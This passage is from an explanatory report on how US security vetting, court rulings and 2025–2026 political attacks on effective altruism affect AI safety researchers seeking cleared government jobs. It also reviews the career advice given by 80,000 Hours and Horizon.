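Clearance holders can face a difficult process even when the law protects their opinions. Bigley wrote that agencies had become more aggressive about speech they considered extremist, and that his office had fought several unconstitutional attempts in a single year to revoke clearances over protected speech. Even the successful appeals were long, expensive and stressful. His clients were already in trouble, so his experience can't show how common such cases are. John Berry, who has represented clearance holders for more than 25 years, writes on ClearanceJobs that most will never lose a clearance simply for expressing lawful opinions, and that investigators usually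 look for patterns rather than isolated remarks.

### What investigators may read online

The Security Executive Agent's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), or SEAD 5, lets investigators read an applicant's public posts if they are relevant to the guidelines. ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016) explains that the policy doesn't require them to look, but widely read bloggers should still assume that investigators will read their posts.

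SEAD 5 defines social media as any site or app where users create and share content. That covers blogs, discussion forums and probably comments on code repositories. Material that anyone can get by subscribing or paying counts as public, so putting an essay behind a paywall doesn't keep it from investigators.

Under SEAD 5, investigators may not demand passwords, make an applicant log in to a private account, send a friend request to get around privacy settings, or ask someone else to get around them. A closed group chat is therefore mostly off limits, though a member could still describe it in an interview. Investigators may intentionally collect information only about the applicant, unless they find a national security concern or something they must report as a crime, so a friend's alarming posts shouldn't normally end up in the applicant's file.

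An agency can't deny someone a clearance solely because of an unverified post. Investigators must make a serious effort to confirm that the applicant wrote it, and must look further into anything that could be disqualifying. This should help people whose old jokes or thought experiments look bad out of context, which is a risk in a field where people casually debate hypothetical disasters.

Investigators can begin looking at an applicant's posts only after the applicant signs a release. The release lasts as long as the person needs eligibility, according to *Social Media on the SF-86*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers. Deleting old posts offers little protection, because other people may have saved copies. Investigators may find it harder to connect a pseudonym with its owner, but a secret account that would embarrass its owner can make that person vulnerable to blackmail, which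 Guideline E covers.

Vetting is becoming more automated. A DCSA official said in June 2026 that the agency was trying to use AI for very small vetting decisions that then go to a human (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Under SEAD 5, agencies are also supposed to automate social media checks as far as practicable. Software could search ten years of blog posts much faster than an investigator, but it might also flag many harmless ones.

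### Foreign friends, housemates and partners

Guideline B, on foreign influence, may affect more AI safety researchers than Guideline A because the field is international. The concern is that an applicant could have divided loyalties, or that a foreign government could manipulate or pressure them. A relationship with a foreign relative, friend or colleague, or with anyone the applicant lives with regardless of citizenship, is a potential problem if it increases that risk. The country also matters, especially if its government is known to target Americans for secrets.

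Casual and infrequent contact can mitigate the concern, as can a relationship and country that make a conflict of loyalties unlikely. Deep ties to the United States can also help, as can promptly reporting foreign contacts when an agency requires it.

Applicants must list foreigners with whom they have "close and/or continuing" contact and to whom they are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. The old form covers the previous seven years and includes contact by email and social media. "Common interests" could cover many people in the AI safety movement, since a shared interest is what connects them. An applicant who speaks every week to five British and Canadian researchers about AI safety should probably list all five and explain the connection. Applicants usually don't need to list someone they met once at a conference.

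Naturalised Americans and dual US citizens aren't foreign nationals for this purpose. Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to give whatever details they already have about a foreign contact, and usually not to write to the person for the rest.

Shared houses are common among AI safety researchers, particularly around San Francisco. The job-board guide *‘Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation’* distinguishes a roommate, who only splits the rent, from a cohabitant, such as a long-term partner, whose own foreign contacts the applicant may have to list. Applicants should list a foreign housemate who is also a close friend as a foreign contact on the form.

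Walsh and colleagues warn that living with someone who uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, can raise concerns even if the applicant doesn't use them. The applicant might need to show that they have distanced themselves from the drug use, which may mean moving out.

### Work with Chinese researchers

Joint work with Chinese researchers will probably get more attention than similar work with Canadians, but it isn't automatically disqualifying. A single paper with a co-author in Beijing, written mostly through a shared document, should be fairly easy to explain. A close friendship with someone at a Chinese military university would be much harder to explain, even if the two friends only discussed AI safety. The adjudicator has to judge whether anyone could exploit the relationship, which can happen even when its purpose is good.

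Other questions on the old form cover conferences abroad, advice to foreign organisations and contact with foreign governments. A researcher who has attended meetings in London and advised Britain's AI Security Institute may therefore have a lot to report, though none of it is improper. Good records of dates, names and funding will save time.

### Grants and outside activities

A small grant that ended two years ago is unlikely to create much conflict of interest if it came from a British foundation. A continuing salary from a foreign organisation is more likely to create one. Guideline B covers substantial foreign financial interests, and Guideline L covers paid or voluntary work for any foreign person or organisation.

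Guideline L covers outside activities because they can conflict with a person's security duties or make a leak more likely. Potentially disqualifying activities include work for any organisation, even an American one, that analyses, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. That describes many AI policy think tanks. The guideline could also cover an unpaid seat on an AI safety nonprofit's board or a weekend job editing reports on chip exports.

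An applicant can usually resolve a Guideline L concern about an outside activity by asking the agency's security office, which may decide that the activity creates no conflict, or by giving the activity up when told to. Past work at a think tank is therefore rarely a problem under this guideline, as long as the applicant reports it. But someone who hopes to keep advising three nonprofits while working at the NSA may have to drop some or all of them.

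### Past drug use and the 2026 marijuana change

Guideline H covers illegal drugs and the misuse of legal ones, including taking someone else's prescription stimulants. The concern is that drugs impair people and that people who break drug laws may break other rules. Disqualifying conditions include any misuse, a positive test, buying or selling drugs, use while holding a clearance, and an unwillingness to commit to stopping.

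An applicant can mitigate past drug use by showing that it was long ago, infrequent or unlikely to recur. They can also acknowledge the use, establish a pattern of abstinence, avoid the people and places associated with it, and sign a statement that any future use is grounds for losing their eligibility. SEAD 4 sets no fixed waiting period, but some agencies expect a longer wait than others. In December 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but shouldn't decide a case by itself.

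The Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and SEAD 4 allows no waiver of that rule. The rule applies even where state law permits the drug, because clearance decisions follow federal law.

In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana, and approved medicines that contain marijuana, into a less restricted federal category. This has no practical effect on clearances, according to Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026). Guideline H covers drugs in all five federal categories, so it still covers marijuana. The department also planned hearings from 29 June on moving other marijuana products, but moving them wouldn't solve the problem for applicants either unless the clearance rules changed too.

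The new questionnaire asks about marijuana separately from other illegal drugs and asks less about past use, according to ClearanceJobs' *Changes to SF-86 Drug Questions Hide a Nasty Surprise for Some Applicants* (2024). Applicants who get the old form must still report drug use from the previous seven years.

### Other changes in 2026

Periodic reinvestigations have ended, but cleared contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). A researcher's foreign contacts and conduct therefore remain relevant long after approval.

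OPM also finished a new rule in June on suitability, the separate test of whether someone's character and conduct fit federal employment. The Performance Accountability Council says the rule clarifies how agencies may evaluate concerns throughout a person's career. This affects the CAISI recruit too, since recent drug use or a false answer can disqualify someone from an unclassified job, though foreign friendships will usually matter less there.

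### What the evidence on refusals shows

There seems to be no recent public breakdown of clearance denials by guideline. Debt is generally thought to be the most common reason for denial in contractor cases, but nobody outside government can calculate how often an applicant with a foreign partner or past marijuana use is denied. Agencies must keep records of everyone they disqualify under the Bond Amendment, so the government has at least some of the data.

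The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) publishes decisions in contested contractor cases, with the applicants' names removed. In March 2026, a DOHA judge refused a clearance to a contractor who hadn't mitigated concerns about drugs (Borgstrom, 2026). The department had sent its statement of reasons seven months earlier, and the applicant had no lawyer. Another 2026 case also concerned drugs. These decisions show that drug use still causes problems for applicants, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of refusal because they leave out people whom the government clears without a dispute.

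No public clearance decision seems to depend on an applicant's writing about AI risk. That is mildly reassuring, but probably few AI safety researchers have applied, and intelligence agencies generally don't publish their decisions. An agency can also withdraw a job offer over an applicant's blog before anyone decides on the clearance, which would leave no public record.

Many people may never apply because they wrongly think they would fail. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the vetting process, but gives no number. Walsh and colleagues wrote their guide partly to correct mistaken fears of failing, after interviewing people involved in vetting and hearing industry representatives describe their problems with it. They explain that past drug use, debt and foreign relatives don't automatically lead to refusal.

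SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to hold mental health counselling alone against an applicant. This matters in AI safety, where some people see therapists because they expect a catastrophe. An applicant who avoids treatment to protect a future clearance has probably misunderstood the rules and made a poor decision about their health.

The guide's reassurances warrant slight skepticism, because RAND wrote it for a government that wants more people to apply. For example, the guide says the process isn't arbitrary. The standards are public, but two reasonable adjudicators could disagree about how much an applicant's close Chinese friend matters.

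Walsh and colleagues also say the government expects applicants to complete the form in their own words rather than rely on AI.

### Why courts rarely help

Someone refused a clearance can usually challenge the decision inside the agency. Executive Order 12968 generally entitles them to written reasons, a chance to see the documents, a chance to reply, a lawyer at their own expense, and an appeal to a panel. Agencies can withhold some of these to protect national security.

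Courts offer much less. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State in 1983 after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and a drinking problem. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board couldn't review the reasons for the denial, though it could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures.

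The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whether someone will protect secrets is a job for the executive branch. Judges have since applied the ruling broadly, and they rarely ask whether an adjudicator was right to worry about, for example, an applicant's boyfriend in Shanghai.

Constitutional claims are a narrow exception. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the CIA had dismissed a man after he said he was gay, and the Supreme Court let him pursue constitutional claims in court. An applicant might similarly argue that an agency had punished them for protected speech. Bigley describes the test as a "colorable constitutional claim", meaning one with at least a plausible legal basis.

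Lower courts have disagreed about how far this exception applies to disputes over clearances themselves. An applicant would also have to prove that the agency refused the clearance because of their essays, when it could point to a foreign housemate or old drug use instead. Recent revocations for political reasons have tested the exception, but an AI safety researcher who takes a cleared job can't count on a judge to protect that job.

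### An applicant with a blog, a British partner and past marijuana use

Suppose an American researcher has a conditional offer from the NSA. They argue on their widely read blog that AI will probably cause human extinction and that governments should halt its development. They live with a British partner who works for a charity. They smoked marijuana about once a month in California until two years ago.

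The applicant's marijuana use is the most serious problem, because they broke federal law repeatedly and fairly recently. But they didn't hold a clearance then, they have stopped, and they can sign a statement promising not to start again. They have a good case for mitigation if they report all of it, but they will probably be refused for dishonesty if they leave it out and a former housemate mentions it to an investigator.

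The applicant's British partner will require more paperwork. The applicant must report the relationship and any of the partner's foreign contacts the form covers, possibly including parents and closest friends. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, so the risk of pressure from its government is low. The adjudicator would want to know more if the partner worked for a foreign government or had close relatives in China. They would also care whether the partner still smokes marijuana at home.

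An applicant's blog is probably the least important fact in vetting, although it is the most visible. An investigator may ask whether the applicant would follow orders they think increase the risk of extinction, or keep a secret they think the public needs to know. The applicant should have a truthful answer ready, because the question is fair and directly relevant to the job.

| Fact | Easier to mitigate | Much harder to mitigate |
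|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | Stopped two years ago and fully reported | Used since applying, or missing from the form |
| British partner | Works for a charity, with all required contacts reported | Works for a foreign government, or still uses marijuana at home |
| Blog | Predicts extinction and calls for a treaty | Praises sabotage or tells officials to leak |

If the easier version of all three facts is true, the applicant would probably be found eligible, though the NSA could want a longer period without drugs. They should reread their old posts before filling out the form, because a forgotten post from last year about getting high at a party would hurt their application far more than many posts about AI catastrophe.

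## Political objections to officials with AI safety ties

A researcher who passes every security check can still lose a government job because of their past employers, funders or friends. Clearance adjudicators have to apply published guidelines and usually give reasons for a refusal, but a White House official who dislikes a candidate's connections can tell the agency to pick someone else. The clearest public case is Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who lost the top job at CAISI within days in April 2026. Most of the other evidence is public criticism of prominent people and groups, so nobody can tell how often hiring managers quietly pass over less prominent candidates.

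### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon ran the fellowship. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the main funder of both AI safety and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

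A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most of the city's well-funded new AI think tanks also had links to EA. Some of these think tanks wanted limits on developing advanced models.

The funding is well documented, but the fellows' effect is much less clear because public records rarely show how a Senate aide influenced a bill.

Critics objected first to how much of the money came from one foundation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary that draws on Politico. An official might read a RAND report, ask a Horizon fellow about it, hear from a new think tank, and take these as three independent opinions without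 realising that the same foundation had helped pay for all three.

The second complaint was secrecy. Fortune (2023) described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" goes too far, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Horizon advertises its fellowships. But colleagues may never look up who pays a fellow.

Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards hypothetical catastrophes. They also pointed to the network's links with AI companies. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) says that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective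 altruist, though Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy.

The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that licensing advanced AI, an idea popular in the network, would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements. Large companies do usually cope better with fixed compliance costs, but the same is true of rules for drugs and aircraft, and it doesn't settle whether AI needs a licence.

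Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation had no say in how it screened, trained or placed fellows. The New American, a conservative magazine that relayed Politico's findings, also quoted him as saying that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, before they could set up their own legal entity.

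Defenders can add that fellows answer to the office they work in. A fellow can't introduce a bill, and a senator who dislikes the advice can ignore it or dismiss the fellow. The arrangement is also common. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, often with salaries from scientific societies, and in 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies helped fund a group of its AI fellows in the Senate.

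These are good answers to the charge that a billionaire secretly controls AI policy. They are weaker answers to concerns about concentrated funding, because a foundation can decide which fellowships exist without selecting the fellows. More funders would help, as would fellows telling their new colleagues who pays them before the press reports it.

This route into government stayed open despite the controversy. In June 2026 Horizon launched and openly advertised a new fellowship to move AI experts into federal offices on an accelerated timeline.

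### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over the planned appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He had also started the evaluation project that became METR, a leading independent tester of AI models.

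The story relied on at least two anonymous sources. According to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, the staff reportedly feared that Christiano's association with EA and with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, could compromise the institute's objectivity.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him anyway the next month and said she had chosen people who were "the best in their fields". Ars Technica found no public sign of NIST staff planning to leave over the decision, and the Commerce Department wouldn't comment on staffing. Some people at NIST may well have objected, but there is no public evidence that anyone resigned.

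Their reported worry was reasonable, even if the threat was exaggerated. NIST depends on companies and scientists accepting its measurements, and some would find them harder to accept if the head of AI safety already had a reputation for expecting disaster. But it would also be hard to find someone who knows how to test advanced models and has never formed a strong view about them.

Planned layoffs soon became a bigger problem for the institute's staff. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) warned that the Trump administration's cuts could be fatal for the institute because most of its employees were still on probation. New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when agencies can dismiss them more easily. The institute survived under a new name, but a researcher who joins any agency now will start with the same weak protection, whatever their views on AI.

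### Attacks since 2025

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to 404 Media, he was replying to an essay by one of the company's founders. Raji had made much the same argument about licensing two years earlier, from a very different political position.

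In the next dispute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", as Mitchell recounts. Hegseth also attacked EA by name for "sanctimonious rhetoric" that he said was meant to force the military into submission, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). In September 2026, a divided federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company's models, Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported.

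The attacks became much broader that month, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its research chief, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind EA and AI safety "pretty dystopian". Sacks, by then an outside adviser, talked about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a coordinated effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. On the same day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) updated the funding complaint for the Washington Examiner's conservative readers.

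Effective altruism is an easy political target. About 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and they are mostly young, male, white and highly educated. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud.

Officials made all of these attacks on the record, but none came with a rule against hiring people with EA or AI safety ties, and the administration has been more pragmatic in practice than its slogans suggest. Mitchell noted a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. NSPM-11 also requires the Office of Personnel Management to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts for agencies to call on.

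Still, the Defense Department, which posted the slogan, oversees the NSA, the agency with the most important cleared jobs in AI evaluation. An NSA hiring manager can see, even without a written rule, that hiring someone from an EA organisation could cause trouble with the leadership.

### Collin Burns and the CAISI directorship

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. It had started the paperwork when it instead gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

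According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. This is probably true, since Commerce had already decided that Burns was qualified and the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. But the department gave no reason, so the public evidence for the motive is still press reporting.

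If the Post is right, the objection was to a particular employer. Nobody seems to have complained about Burns's time at OpenAI or views on AI risk, so a university researcher with the same views might have kept the job. The case also shows that the White House can override an agency's offer for a senior post. Burns's career was publicly known, and Commerce presumably had no objection to it until the White House did.

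Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the agency still had no permanent head in November. Nothing public connects Fall's resignation with AI safety ties, so it shouldn't count as a second example. Horizon mentioned in June that some AI staff had left the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, but it didn't suggest that their affiliations were the reason.

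### Clearances as a political weapon

Burns lost a job, but presidents can also revoke clearances. In March 2025 Trump ordered every agency to revoke any active clearances held by a list of named people and to end their access to classified information. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, among the targets. In August the administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on AI. Nothing public suggests that his AI work was the reason.

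Unlike some of the politicians on the March list, Mark Zaid had a practical use for a clearance. He is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence staff, and some of his cases require access to classified material. He sued in May 2025. That December, Judge Amir Ali blocked the order for Zaid but not for the 14 other people it named, PBS reported. Ali wrote that the case involved "the government's retribution against a lawyer" for representing people who complained about the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025).

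The ruling still lets agencies review Zaid's clearance in the ordinary way, as Particle's *Judge Blocks Trump Order Revoking Mark Zaid's Security Clearance* explains. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026), which covered the hearing papers, reports that the government agreed to obey the injunction while it appealed but did not rule out revoking the clearance again for new reasons. By then, Zaid had been without his clearance for about ten months.

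Trump also targeted whole law firms. His orders against Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sought to suspend their lawyers' clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Four trial judges struck the orders down. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court it would drop its appeals, then decided to pursue them after all.

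The appeals court heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May 2026. Paul Clement, the firms' lawyer, argued that Trump had skipped the 13-part analysis that agencies normally apply to each person (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). He gave the example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who had received a clearance in February 2025 after exhaustive individual vetting (The Texas Lawbook quotes the exchange). The firm-wide suspension then covered that lawyer too.

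The government's lawyer said that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is the holder's race, religion, or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). This extends the Supreme Court's *Egan* ruling, which kept judges from reviewing ordinary clearance decisions, about as far as possible. The judges questioned whether the orders were a defensible use of the president's authority, but they had not ruled by June, according to the Knight Institute, which supports Zaid.

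A separate case may be more relevant to someone who joins an intelligence agency. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence fired officers over their assignments on diversity and accessibility. In July 2026, a split appeals court panel ordered both agencies to let the officers appeal their dismissals (Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government asked the full court to reconsider in August (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). If the officers win, they can appeal their dismissals, but they won't necessarily get their jobs back.

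Those officers had been doing work the government assigned them. An AI evaluator could be in a similar position if a future administration decided that testing models for catastrophic risks had been a partisan project. The danger could come from either party. A researcher who builds the NSA's benchmark under Trump may find that a Democratic successor distrusts people who did well at the agency during his term.

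### How long a clearance keeps its value

A clearance is less likely to help for the rest of a career than people often suggest. Eligibility lapses after a time outside cleared work, and the revocations since 2025 are another reason to discount a clearance's long-term value.

The discount should be small for most people. The two lists of named individuals cover about fifty people, while millions are eligible for access to classified information. The law firm orders affected more people, but trial judges have blocked them. No known order has targeted AI safety researchers, staff at EA organisations or former Anthropic employees as a group.

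Trump's targets, though, were mostly prominent opponents, people involved in investigations or intelligence disputes, and lawyers whose clients he disliked. The risk is small for an evaluator who moves quietly from the NSA to a defence contractor, but much larger for a former official who testifies against the president's AI policy and appears on television every week. Many AI safety researchers hope to use their government experience in this public way.

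The government can also revoke someone's access in a day, as it did with Oppenheimer, but that person remains bound to secrecy for life.

Taking an unattractive cleared job mainly to get the clearance would therefore be a mistake. The job should be worth doing for the years it is likely to last. A researcher whose clearance is revoked will still have what they learned about how agencies make decisions, and the trust of colleagues who later move elsewhere in government.

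### What one appointment does to everyone else

Political attacks on one official can hurt people who have never met them. Suppose a well-known campaigner for an AI pause became CAISSI's director and published a test showing that a popular model was dangerous. Even if the test were excellent, the developer's allies would focus on the director's old essays. Other researchers would then find it harder to get hired, and a Republican senator who privately agreed with the result would have a reason to stay quiet. Forlini reports that some people already fear the attacks on EA will break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

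In a letter copied to the White House chief of staff and the NSA director, among others, Senator Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI's "informed experts" and asked for more of their research. He argued from American competitiveness and presented the work as useful to business, which is probably a better approach with this administration than predicting extinction.

The attacks also don't seem to have persuaded the public. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and says that concern had grown since the campaign began. Trump's position also shifted a little. Within weeks of calling the risk a hoax, he asked AI companies to police themselves, and by November he had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, according to ABC News. Sacks was co-chair of that advisory council in June, so AI safety researchers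 may not like the report.

If everyone who has spent years testing models stays out of government to avoid looking partisan, people with less experience will design the NSA's benchmark. CAISI's long search for a director suggests that ideal replacements are hard to find.

The two concerns mostly apply to different jobs. The case for staying out of government is strongest for a famous advocate seeking a top post, because the appointment becomes news. It is weak for an unknown engineer who wants to test models, since few reporters or White House aides will look up that person's grants.

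Hiding AI safety connections is a bad idea for candidates, even apart from the risks of a false answer on the clearance form. Critics have been saying since 2023 that AI safety people work through undisclosed networks, and an official caught concealing an EA grant would give them their best evidence yet. A candidate who tells the hiring manager about the grant at the start may lose the offer, but the manager can't later claim to be surprised by it.

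## What career advisers and researchers have recommended

Career advisers who work on AI safety encourage suitable Americans to take government jobs, but they have published little about whether to choose jobs that need a clearance. They mostly treat a clearance as a delay to plan for and a credential that helps with later cleared jobs. Others in the field hold stronger, conflicting views. Some expect the most important AI research to move into secure government facilities, while others think safety researchers should put their effort into warning the public.

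### 80,000 Hours from 2019 to 2026

80,000 Hours has published three guides to US AI policy jobs. In the oldest, written in 2019 and revised in July 2023, it recommended the field to thoughtful Americans with relevant expertise. It warned that the typical person in the field would have little social impact, but thought the work was still worth recommending because a few people, in the right office at the right time, might have a very large impact.

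Most of the mid-level and senior officials it interviewed could describe something important they had achieved. But they said they had rarely made remarkably good things happen, and had more often stopped the government from adopting a policy that would have done unintended harm. A cleared AI researcher would probably have a similar experience, and outsiders would rarely hear about the bad decisions they helped prevent.

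80,000 Hours also tried to estimate influence by dividing the government's discretionary budget among its staff. This gives about $142 million a year for each senior official or political appointee, and $4.6 million for each federal employee in Washington. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the method counts the same money several times and probably overstates the influence of junior staff by a lot. The figures are almost no help in judging the influence of a job at the NSA, where a researcher could control no budget and still choose the tasks in a benchmark.

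In the same article, 80,000 Hours generally preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior job in Washington. It argued that the companies mattered more to AI development in the short term, had fewer senior people and taught their staff more about AI. It also expected people to move from a company into government relatively easily later. The first argument still looks right, but the second now looks much weaker for at least one company, since Collin Burns reportedly lost the CAISI directorship over a past job at Anthropic.

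As of November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* described a clearance as a "highly valuable credential" that makes people more competitive for other cleared jobs. This description appears only in a footnote. In another footnote, the guide advises people to apply for cleared roles at least nine months before they want to start. It lists the White House, Commerce and Defense among the most promising places to work, and notes that most White House roles require a clearance.

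In that guide, 80,000 Hours advised most of its readers to invest in skills, contacts and credentials, except those who are confident that AI could match humans at most work by 2027 or earlier. Those people should give the credential almost no weight and ask what a cleared job would let them do in its first year.

The newest guide is 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review based on what the organisation calls a medium-depth investigation. 80,000 Hours says government work may be the best way for well-suited people to have a social impact, because putting a good idea into practice is often harder than thinking of one. It generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, but it makes an exception for people with a lot of relevant experience outside government, which favours established AI researchers.

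The review also warns that government jobs carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. One example is giving people the false impression that someone is managing the risks. This is a particular worry with classified testing, because the public hears that the NSA evaluates AI models but can't find out how well.

In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours is much less enthusiastic about the Defense Department. It sees "significant potential for harm" there and hasn't recommended many of the department's roles, but it doesn't specify the harm. The review lists the intelligence community separately, without a similar warning, and the NSA belongs to both. A researcher with an NSA offer could therefore cite the review for or against accepting it. 80,000 Hours may be thinking mainly of weapons work, though this is a guess. If so, an evaluation job would deserve its own assessment.

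### Would 200 entrants produce 20 senior officials?

In its 2019 article, 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least that many senior offices to deal with the subject. It assumed that a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior position, so it would take perhaps 200 entrants to produce 20 senior people.

According to the same article, about 12,000 people are political appointees or members of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the career civil service, and about 370,000 federal employees work in Washington. If everyone in those senior posts came from the Washington workforce, the average employee there would spend roughly 3.2% of their career in one. 80,000 Hours gave a figure of 6% for the Senior Executive Service alone, without showing the calculation, and guessed that its readers would do better than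 average.

On these numbers, a 10% chance of ever reaching a senior post is quite plausible. If people who reach one stay for a quarter of their careers, about 13% of employees must reach one at some point. But filling 20 offices requires 20 people at the same time, and at any given moment most of the 200 entrants would still be too junior.

| Average share of a career spent in senior posts | Senior at any one time, out of 200 | Entrants needed for 20 at once |
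|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 200 |
| 6%, the figure 80,000 Hours gives | 12 | About 330 |
| 3.2%, from its staff figures | 6 or 7 | About 620 |

The estimate is probably too low by a factor of two or three for average employees. Ambitious people with good credentials should do better than average, though 80,000 Hours had no data on how much better. Some experts also enter senior roles directly, as Paul Christiano did when he joined the US AI Safety Institute.

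Most career civil servants need many years to reach the top grade, and the main decisions about advanced AI may come well before then. Political appointees can arrive faster, but *Considerations around career costs of political donations* puts the number of such posts at only about 4,000, a tiny fraction of which are relevant to AI safety.

The estimate also applies to the field as a whole. Even if 200 people should enter government, it could be wrong for a particular researcher to be one of them, depending on what that person would otherwise do, which the estimate leaves out. 80,000 Hours made the same point about its own figure.

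### Horizon's case for entering quickly

In June 2026, Horizon wrote that clearances were "unusually valuable right now for immediate entry", although many relevant roles didn't require one. That is a good reason for someone with an active clearance to apply, but not for others to seek a first clearance, because Horizon estimates that the kind the NSA usually requires can take a year or more.

Horizon also thought the following six months might be among the best and most important times to try public service. By December 2026 that period had almost ended, and many people who applied for a first cleared job in June would still have been waiting to start it. For someone without a clearance who wanted to help quickly, the advice was therefore a reason to seek an unclassified post.

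Horizon's view of technical experts is more encouraging than advice given a few years earlier. One piece of advice from a series of talks on US policy careers in the summer of 2021 was that even world experts rarely get to use their expertise in government, except in laboratories or in subjects policymakers often need, such as cryptography. Horizon now says that people who understand both AI and security are extremely scarce, and thinks a specialist in one can quickly learn enough about the other. It adds that a scientist at a technical agency may end up advising informally on policy.

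Both pieces of advice could have been right at the time. In 2021 the NSA had no order to build a benchmark for frontier AI models. The older warning is still worth remembering, though, because an agency can hire an AI expert for a job that uses very little of their expertise.

Horizon gave this advice in the post that advertised its new fellowship. It also runs a careers site with a longer guide to clearances, and 80,000 Hours sends its readers there for details, so someone who consults both organisations gets much of the clearance advice from Horizon. Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's early fellowships, and 80,000 Hours named Open Philanthropy as its own largest funder in the revised 2019 article. The two organisations therefore shouldn't count as fully independent advisers.

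### Keeping a low profile or becoming known

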